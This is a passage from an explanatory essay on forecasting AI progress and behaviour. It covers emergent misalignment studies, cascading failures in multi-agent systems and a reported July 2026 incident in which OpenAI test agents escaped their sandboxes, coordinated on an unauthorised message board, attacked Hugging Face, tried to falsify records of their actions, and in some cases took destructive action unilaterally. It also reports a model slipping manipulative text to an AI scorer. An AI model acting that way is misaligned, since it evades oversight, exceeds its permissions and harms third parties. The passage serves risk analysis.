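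These participants were not cautious about every technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that continued the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than the formula. The accurate forecasters did not share a view of the long-term risks, so their scores are little help in choosing between high and low estimates of the probability of extinction.

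Predictions of test scores were more accurate in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest collected predictions for the end of that year from 421 people. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the 2025 outcomes.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
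|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The group's forecasts were almost exactly right for mathematics and machine-learning research but 20 percentage points too low for cybersecurity, partly because some respondents thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores that might alarm people. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

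Flaws in the test may explain the overestimate on software repairs more than errors by the forecasters do. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down to 80%. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, so a system that solved all the others and none of these would score 84%. A system could score higher, since Epoch AI found that models had between them solved 87% of the problems, but the faulty tests make 88% look unreachable for reasons unrelated to skill.

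A more select panel did worse on another programming test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best system would score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment on the post, the section had only 15 problems. The experts had therefore expected about two correct answers and the model gave five, a much smaller miss than an error of four years suggests.

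Nobody can score forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) this way, because AGI has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'. They also report that estimates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still forecasts 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

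Forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a median of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasters also revise their dates in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch.

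The shift towards earlier dates appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Sarma and colleagues treat this agreement as strong evidence of the direction of change, but warn that forecasters and AI developers share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

Forecasts can also alter the events they describe. Moore's law began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip, which the semiconductor industry then used as a timetable. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every firm knew it would fall behind if it did not keep to the predicted pace. A forecast that AGI is near can attract money and staff and so bring it nearer, or it can prompt regulation that delays it. A forecast may therefore prove accurate partly because people acted on it, and one that proves wrong may still have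 been reasonable when it was published.

### How a given system will behave

A developer can measure how a system behaves in a test but may not know how it will behave elsewhere. Emergent misalignment is the best-known recent surprise of this kind. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. The 6,000 examples paired requests for computer code with answers that contained security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for dictators and recommendations to commit crimes. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the rate at roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

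Training on secure code did not have this effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The effect also largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent purpose of the answers also mattered.

Some evidence suggests that experts did not foresee the result. An anonymous blog post, Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), reports that AI safety experts failed to predict, in a pre-registered survey, that narrow harmful training would cause broader misalignment. The blog is a weak source, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), also calls the effect surprising, because the concept a person would use for the training ("insecure code")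 is very different from the one that describes the result ("generally evil").

Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. To find out why, they used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into about 2 million features, and looked for features that had become more active after the training. One corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. They could sometimes use this feature to detect that a training procedure was causing misalignment before it showed in the model's answers.

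Later work has made the effect partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how it would score on particular questions afterwards. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that a model's size and initial alignment both help predict how vulnerable it is. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more, with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for about 36% of the variation between models. The pattern may only show that these models are more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

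The effect also varies between models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four model families it covered, whereas *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a study that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Small details of the training data can change the outcome too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an initial finding that a few good examples realigned a misaligned model almost at once, then traces most of this effect to differences in response length. Once the lengths were evened out, training could make models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles.

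A fix for misalignment may be incomplete even if the model passes the usual tests. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions after it was retrained on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. When researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding examples, a substantial share of the model's answers to two of the eight questions were again misaligned.

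More of the same testing would not have revealed this. If a model gives no bad answers in 240 trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.2%, but only for questions like those in the test. Touzet and colleagues likewise think that laboratory testing in general is unlikely to give certainty about how a system will behave in other environments or with real users.

### Predicting a more capable agent

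In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a different argument, that better tests could never solve the problem because people cannot predict an agent more intelligent than they are. Suppose a beginner at chess could always predict a world champion's moves. The beginner could then play those moves and be as strong as the champion, which contradicts the assumption that the beginner is weaker.

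This proves that the beginner can't foresee every move by reasoning alone, but the beginner may still foresee some. Most beginners would expect a champion to recapture a queen, for example. Prediction by other means also remains possible. Someone with an exact copy of a chess program that has no random element can find out each of its moves in advance by running the copy. Developers do something similar when they test a system before releasing it. However, the copy is a reliable guide only if it faces the same position as the original, and a test rarely reproduces real-world conditions exactly.

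In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that believing Garry Kasparov is a brilliant chess player means expecting him to win, even if one can't predict his moves. Chess ratings quantify this expectation. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99, and neither calculation requires predicting any moves.

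The calculation relies on the rules of chess, which fix what both players are trying to achieve, and on thousands of past games, which show how good each player is. An AI system working on a benchmark has a similarly fixed goal, so its results are fairly predictable even when its methods are not. Outside such tests, developers may not know what a system will aim for. Emergent misalignment shows that developers can unintentionally change a system's behaviour across many subjects. Greater skill would make an unknown aim more dangerous without making it easier to identify.

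Yudkowsky uses the chess example as a warning. If a far more capable agent had aims that conflicted with people's, he would expect people to lose, whatever actions it chose. That forecast requires evidence that the agent has such aims and that its superiority extends to the real world, where it would have to deal with institutions, physical limits and other agents. The argument from superior capability doesn't provide evidence for either point, but it does give developers a reason not to base a safety plan on a complete list of the actions they expect the agent to take.

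### Effects in use

Forecasters who correctly predict what an AI system can do may still mispredict its effects. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but tripling the more accurate figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents underestimated revenue but overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

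The forecasters also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the three decisions were unrelated, the forecasts implied about a 12% chance of that result, which is too high to prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated. According to Epoch AI, many of them doubted that AI could invent a truly new threat. They seem to have been right about that, but useful help for people with only basic training was enough for the higher rating. They were also predicting how a company would rate its own products, and OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score that forecast.

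The effects of AI can be hard to judge even after they have happened. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR of experienced programmers using the AI tools of early 2025. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may not apply today, but the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust workers' estimates of their own gains.

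The same review cites an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities and substantially worse work on tasks outside them. Two firms could therefore use the same system for different tasks and see opposite results. National statistics are also inconclusive. A study of Denmark found hardly any effect of AI on the labour market up to early 2024, but electricity took decades to raise measured productivity, so the Danish figures are consistent with AI being either a minor technology or a major one in its early years.

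## Failures in interconnected systems

Even a thorough test of one AI system leaves out the other systems it will interact with. In 2011, two sellers on Amazon used computer programs to price the same biology book. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices and found that one program set its price at 0.998 times its rival's and the other at 1.27 times. The first rule slightly undercuts a competitor and the second adds a margin, so neither looks dangerous alone. Together they raised both prices by about 27% in every round of updates, until the book cost more than $23 million. Manheim (2018) cites the case in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* as evidence that even the simplest interacting programs can run out of control.

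Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted this by multiplying 0.998 by 1.27, which gives a number above 1. The calculation is much harder in larger systems. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1962 that a complex system has many parts that interact in a non-simple way, so it is "not a trivial matter" to infer the properties of the whole from those of the parts and the laws of their interaction. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) applies his definition to AI.

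Interconnected systems are hard to analyse partly because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, but a hundred parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and any of these might behave in a way that its members do not. Systems whose parts learn are harder still, because the parts change in response to one another. Manheim gives the example of poker, where a third player multiplies the number of possible deals roughly a thousandfold and every player must also allow for what the others infer from the betting.

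### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He attributed this to interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity if its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It has tight coupling if each step follows so quickly from the last that there is no time to stop and correct a fault.

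His main case of interactive complexity was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 1979 a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the command to close it had been sent. They also believed, from another instrument, that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. None of these faults was disastrous alone, but together they misled the operators about the state of the reactor.

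Perrow expected the worst accidents in systems that have both hidden interactions and tight coupling, where something surprising happens and nobody has time to work out what it is. A dam has few hidden interactions but is very tightly coupled, because once the wall gives way nobody can repair it before the water reaches the valley. University departments affect one another in obscure ways, but they are loosely coupled, so there is usually time to correct a mistake in the timetable.

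A firm that lets AI agents place orders, move money and write software for one another may be adding both features. It can loosen the coupling by requiring a person to approve certain steps, but it then loses some of the speed it bought the agents for.

### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers often protect a dangerous system with several safeguards, assuming they will not all fail together. In a common-cause failure, the safeguards fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier, a design or an input. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed flooded nearly all the backup generators. Having several generators was little help because the same tsunami could reach most of them.

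Suppose two safeguards each fail 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, they fail together 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or once in 400. Now suppose a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. That cause occurs 1% of the time. The other failures, about 4% for each safeguard, coincide about 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the time. The safeguards therefore fail together about 1.16% of the time, more than four times as often as independent safeguards would. The table extends the calculation to more safeguards of the same kind.

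| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.00% |

When safeguards share a cause of failure, adding more of them cannot bring the combined failure rate below 1%. Halving the proportion of each safeguard's failures that come from the shared cause, from a fifth to a tenth, lowers the rate for two safeguards to 0.70%. This is a bigger improvement than adding a third and fourth safeguard.

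Testing the two safeguards separately would not reveal the shared cause, because each would fail 5% of the time with or without it. A tester has to try them together. In 1,000 joint trials, both safeguards would fail together two or three times on average if they were independent, and about twelve times if they had the shared cause.

AI developers have particular reason to worry about shared causes of failure because the most capable models are so expensive to train that few organisations make them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect a small number of similar models to power many different agents. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another's work, both may miss the same error.

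A safeguard can also fail because the system it guards manipulates it. Hammond and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how certain phrases can manipulate other models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. When they told it that another language model would do the scoring, 4% of its reviews included text meant to manipulate the scorer, and some of those received 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. None of its reviews did so when they told it that people would do the scoring. The training documents had described the trick, so the experiment shows that a model can apply it without being instructed to, but not that a model would invent it.

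### Cascades

In a cascade, unlike in the generator failures at Fukushima, one failure triggers others. In August 2003, a few power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down. Their load moved to other lines, which overloaded in turn, until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Kolt and colleagues point out that a cascade can also pass between networks. A power cut can take down internet services that the power network depends on, causing further power cuts.

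Suppose each failure triggers an average of R further failures. Those trigger R² more on average, and so on, so the expected total is 1 + R + R² + R³ + ..., which equals 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1. If R is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and a cascade may continue until the system runs out of parts or somebody stops it.

| R | Expected total failures | Expected total if R is 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|
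| 0.5 | 2 | 2.04 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | no limit |

When R is close to 1, a small error in R can lead to a very large error in estimated harm. If R is 0.99, an error of 0.01 can be the difference between a hundred failures and an unlimited number, whereas the same error hardly matters if R is 0.5.

Past cascades may not be enough to estimate R accurately. If a failure could trigger any of many others, each with a small probability, it triggers none about 41% of the time when R is 0.9 and 37% when R is 0.99. An observer would need many cascades to tell the two systems apart, although the second suffers ten times the average damage. Suppose that engineers have records of 20 cascades with 200 failures in total. The first failure in each cascade had an outside cause, and earlier failures triggered the other 180, so the estimate of R is 180/200 = 0.9. The margin of error is about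 0.13, so the true average could be as low as four failures per cascade, or R could be above 1.

The same arithmetic implies that a modest barrier between parts may prevent most of the expected damage in a system close to the threshold. Cutting R by 0.09 reduces the expected total from 100 to 10 if R starts at 0.99, but only from 2 to 1.7 if it starts at 0.5.

### Feedback and collective behaviour

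Feedback occurs when a system's output returns to it as an input. It can dampen a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room, or amplify it, as happened with the two booksellers' prices. Unlike a cascade, which spreads to new parts, feedback acts again on the parts where it began.

The best-known case involving automated agents is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to the regulators' investigation, an investment firm had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the level of the market. The program set its selling speed by the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, and the price fell further.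 An automatic rule at the exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

Hammond and colleagues report that trading volume was almost eight times that of the same period the day before. They cite later studies which found that the high-speed programs made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances between buyers and sellers, but did not cause it. The selling program would probably have done much less damage in a market where volume was a better sign of real demand. Speed also mattered, because competition had pushed firms to use programs that traded much faster than their human overseers could react.

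Kolt and colleagues describe slower loops in AI. A program that predicts house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those payments become data for its next predictions. Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote, which could compound errors. The evidence on this second loop is mixed. Kolt and colleagues cite studies in which training on such text made models worse, but they also note that this kind of training was central to developing models that reason step by step. Hammond and colleagues mention preliminary work suggesting that the concern is exaggerated.

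Emergent collective behaviour is behaviour that a group shows but none of its members shows alone. A termite colony can build a mound, although no single termite can build one or has a plan of it. This can happen without anything failing, so a search for faulty parts may miss it. As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents had behaved like a single agent with aims of its own.

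### Experiments and conjectures about AI agents

Manheim described five ways in which several AI systems can produce a failure that none would produce alone. Without anyone intending harm, agents may push a system past a limit that none of them can see, or waste resources by competing when their goals are compatible. In the other three, an opponent exploits a system's predictable behaviour, feeds it false or selective information, or takes control of something it relies on.

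In Manheim's model of the unseen limit, ten agents each contribute 10 units of effort, and everyone benefits in proportion to the total until it passes 100, after which the benefit turns into an equal loss. At 100 units the group gains 100, but if one agent then raises its effort to 11, the group loses 101. Overfishing works in a similar way when each fleet sees only its own waters. The model shows that harmless actions can add up to a collapse, but not where the limits are in real systems. Manheim called the failures seen so far "minimally disruptive" and did not expect catastrophes from the rudimentary agents of the time, but he thought the problems would get worse as agents became more sophisticated.

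Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, and agents with different goals may come into conflict. Agents that ought to compete, such as rival sellers, may collude. The classification is useful because the remedies differ. Better communication may help agents that share a goal, for example, but it could make collusion easier. Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including private information, network effects and unstable dynamics.

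Some of these dangers have experimental support. To see how errors build up, Hammond and colleagues took 100 news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite every article repeatedly in different styles and answer the questions from the latest version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step would produce that decline, and an editor who checked a single rewrite might have found it acceptable. Newer models would probably lose less at each step, but the losses can still add up over a long enough chain of rewrites.

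Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jones and others that combined two language models. The stronger model refused harmful requests, while the weaker one had fewer safeguards but less skill. The researchers divided the task of writing insecure code between them, giving the stronger model the difficult parts that looked harmless and the weaker model the easy parts that were harmful. The combination succeeded 43% of the time, while each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, so a safety test of either model alone would have missed most of this ability. The experiment concerns misuse more than spontaneous cooperation between models, because people planned the combination.

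In a third experiment, by Gu and others, a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through networks of up to a million agents as they interacted in the usual way. The number of rounds this took grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. For instance, if the number of affected agents doubled each round, it would reach a million in 20 rounds.

Other claims are still conjecture. Hammond and colleagues suggest that moderation programs on a social network might together shift users' politics, even though each one only filters posts or tries to keep people reading. They also discuss chaos, in which a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different result. Researchers have found chaos in simple games between learning programs, and in some of these it becomes the normal outcome as the number of players grows. Hammond and colleagues knew of no example in frontier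 AI systems. Kolt and colleagues imagine a fault in AI that controls the water supply used to cool the data centres AI runs on. All three scenarios are coherent, but there is no basis yet for estimating how likely they are.

A company that controls all its agents should have the best chance of preventing such failures. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider this case for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. For example, an agent in the personnel department might pass details of a new employee to agents that set up computer access and pay. Reid and colleagues conclude that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They identify six problems:

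- unreliable results that spread from agent to agent
- messages that lose or distort information
- similar models that fail on the same inputs
- agents that endorse one another's errors instead of checking them
- wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or will do
- goals that suit each agent's task but harm the organisation

They recommend testing in stages, from simulation to limited use, so that early mistakes do little harm.

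A year later, the same institute extended the analysis in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes three settings by who can intervene. In the first, one organisation controls every agent and can stop them all. In the second, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, and each can stop only its own agents. In the third, the open internet, an organisation's agents may deal with unknown ones, and no central authority governs them. For example, a bank that finds its agents in a dangerous loop with unknown agents can withdraw its own, but the unknown agents may carry on with another organisation's.

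Kolt and colleagues argue that a regulator who waits for full information may act too late, just as closing borders achieves little once an epidemic has spread. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk by effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", because the worst cascades may be neither until it is too late. The cascade arithmetic supports early action if R is above 1. If R is well below 1, the cascade will soon end on its own, and early restrictions impose a burden for little benefit. A regulator under deep uncertainty may not know which case applies.

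### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents acted together without anyone having arranged it. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, agents got out of their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days to produce it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

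OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the agents' communication back to May, when an agent in training left a note in a shared software service to ask others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began using the service to exchange information. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training in which it had allowed agents to work in teams. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July for security reasons, which erased the messages, but agents still looked for a way to communicate and set up a new board the same day.

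Many of the agents also had the same problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents divided up the work, and one sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some risked their own tasks to run experiments that would provide information for the others. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone.

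The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. This assumption had spread through the message board along with the useful discoveries. METR found that most attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their results.

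*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists what one of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, had not expected. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, had doubted reports that they left one another notes, and had thought that they wanted to steal answers. She was also surprised that agents made sacrifices for the group and tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Part of her surprise came from the limited information available before the investigation rather than from a failed forecast. But the sacrifices and the attempts to falsify records were new kinds of behaviour to someone who studies AI risk professionally.

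OpenAI's staff noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled the security problem in July did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. As at Three Mile Island, the information existed, but the people in charge did not have it in a form they could understand in time.

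The incident is not a clean example of safe agents forming an unsafe group. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had both increased during the training that led to the main model. It had also run the tests without many of the protections it gives its customers. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service made models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure. Better tests of single agents could therefore have revealed part of the danger, but they would not have shown what the agents could achieve by pooling their work.

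Several mechanisms seem to have operated at once. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 5% of the activity. A single internal model produced most of the rest, so many agents had the same tendencies from the start, and messages then drew them into the same project. Nobody can calculate an R from the growth of the group, because OpenAI launched new batches of agents while the board was active. METR warns that a small part of the communication is missing from its data and that it had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis.

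### Running complex systems safely

Perrow's critics point to organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. Starting in the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and called them high-reliability organisations. Their staff train constantly, report small errors and let the person who knows most about a problem take charge of it. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. These practices help staff understand the system better and give them some slack when they need it.

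The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining the safety record of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear war, which favours the optimists, but he found so many dangerous near misses that he judged Perrow's theory the better one. The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow did not say how often accidents should happen, so a long safe period does not refute his theory.

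OpenAI has since adopted some similar practices. It expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimates that its existing monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Such measures could have prevented this incident, but a carrier's crew has the advantage of repeating the same operation thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly. AI developers replace their models every few months, and the lessons from one model may not apply to the next.

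### Links that absorb shocks

Connections can also protect a system. Suppose that ten firms each have reserves of 5 units and one of them loses 12. That firm would fail on its own, but if the ten have agreed to share losses equally, each pays 1.2 and all survive. If the loss is 60, however, each firm must pay 6 under the agreement and all ten fail, when only one would have failed without it. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi found a similar pattern in a 2015 model of banks that lend to one another. Dense links made the banks more stable when shocks were small and less stable when they were large. Whether more links add to the danger therefore depends on the size of the shocks, which is often in dispute.

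AI agents can pass on objections as well as errors. OpenAI reports that some agents refused to join the attack after reading the board, and that a proposal to email a dataset's owner was dropped after another agent objected. A few agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals did not stop the attack, but they suggest that developers might be able to train agents to restrain one another. An agent can also pressure another to continue. One agent had paused because the action seemed unauthorised, but it resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

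### From complexity to deep uncertainty

Interconnection makes uncertainty deep only if people also lack a record of similar failures, or if the system changes so quickly that old records are a poor guide. Power engineers cannot foresee which line will start the next great blackout, but they can estimate from decades of records how often blackouts of a given size occur. On Walker and colleagues' scale, this is Level 2 uncertainty, where analysts can attach probabilities to the possible futures.

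Large groups of AI agents currently meet both conditions. Most of the experiments used older models, few agents or artificial tasks. The Hugging Face incident reached other companies' systems but involved only OpenAI's own agents. In 2025, Reid and colleagues described managing such groups as a young field without established standards. More experiments would narrow the uncertainty, especially if testers measured how often an error in one agent leads to errors in others. But agents in a simulation may trust one another slightly more or less than deployed agents do. If R is close to 1, that difference could determine whether an error dies out or spreads through the whole system.

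## How dependent uncertainties combine

Two safeguards that share a cause of failure fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Claims about the future can also be correlated. A forecast of catastrophe may rely on half a dozen such claims, and a single discovery, such as a reliable way to check an AI system's goals, could change the probability of most of them.

An analyst who combines such claims has to distinguish dependence from interaction, since either can exist without the other. Two events are dependent if learning about one changes the probability of the other. Two factors interact if the effect of one on some outcome varies with the value of the other.

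### Interaction without dependence

A staircase lamp has one switch upstairs and one downstairs. It is on when the switches point the same way and off otherwise. If X₁ and X₂ are the switch positions (+1 for up, −1 for down) and Y is the lamp's state (+1 for on, −1 for off), then Y = X₁ × X₂. We assume that each switch is equally likely to be up or down, whatever the position of the other.

The positions of the upstairs and downstairs switches are independent, but their effects on the lamp interact completely, because whether flipping one turns the lamp on or off depends on the position of the other. Someone who learns the position of either switch alone still has to give the lamp a 50% chance of being on, and needs both positions to know for certain whether the lamp is on.

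Suppose a couple hold shares in the same company in separate accounts. The accounts rise and fall together, so their values are dependent. But the values don't interact, because an extra $100 in one account adds $100 to the couple's wealth however much is in the other.

Analysts use sensitivity indices to measure how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of an output. They usually express that uncertainty as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that an analyst can expect to remove by learning that input alone. Its total index is the share that remains, on average, when the analyst knows every input except that one. In symbols, where E is an average, Var is a variance and the bar means "given":

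Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

For the lamp, Y has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Learning X₁ leaves the mean of Y at 0 whichever value X₁ takes, so the first-order index of X₁ is 0. If the analyst knows X₂ but not X₁, Y still has a variance of 1, so the total index of X₁ is 1. The table compares the lamp with two other outputs that have the same inputs.

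| Output | First-order index of each input | Total index of each input |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂ | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| X₁X₂ (the lamp) | 0 | 1 |

When the inputs are independent, any difference between the two indices comes from interaction. An analyst who studied each switch separately would conclude that neither matters.

Dependence makes the indices harder to interpret. Suppose that only the upstairs switch is connected to the lamp, but a caretaker always sets both switches to the same position. The downstairs switch then has a first-order index of 1, because its position reveals whether the lamp is on. Its total index is 0, because its position adds no information once the analyst knows the position of the upstairs switch. A high first-order index therefore doesn't show that changing the input would change the outcome.

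### Six steps and one unknown fact

Suppose a disaster involves six possible steps whose chances depend on one unknown fact, such as whether AI systems are hard to control. If they are, each step has a 90% chance. If they aren't, each has a 10% chance. The two cases are equally likely, and the steps are otherwise unrelated. Each step considered alone then has a chance of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%.

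If the disaster requires all six steps, its chance is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27%. Treating the steps as independent, each with a 50% chance, would give 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If any one step is enough, the disaster is avoided only when all six steps fail, which by the same calculation has a chance of about 27%.

| What the disaster requires | If the steps were independent | With the shared unknown fact |
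|---|---|---|
| All six steps | 1.6% | 27% |
| Any one step | 98% | 73% |

Ignoring this kind of dependence makes a disaster with many requirements look too unlikely and a disaster with many possible routes look too likely. But if an early step alarmed people into preventing the later ones, dependence would instead lower the chance of all six below 1.6%. If the analyst knows only that each step has a 50% chance, the chance that all six happen could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, and the chance that at least one happens anywhere from 50% to 100%.

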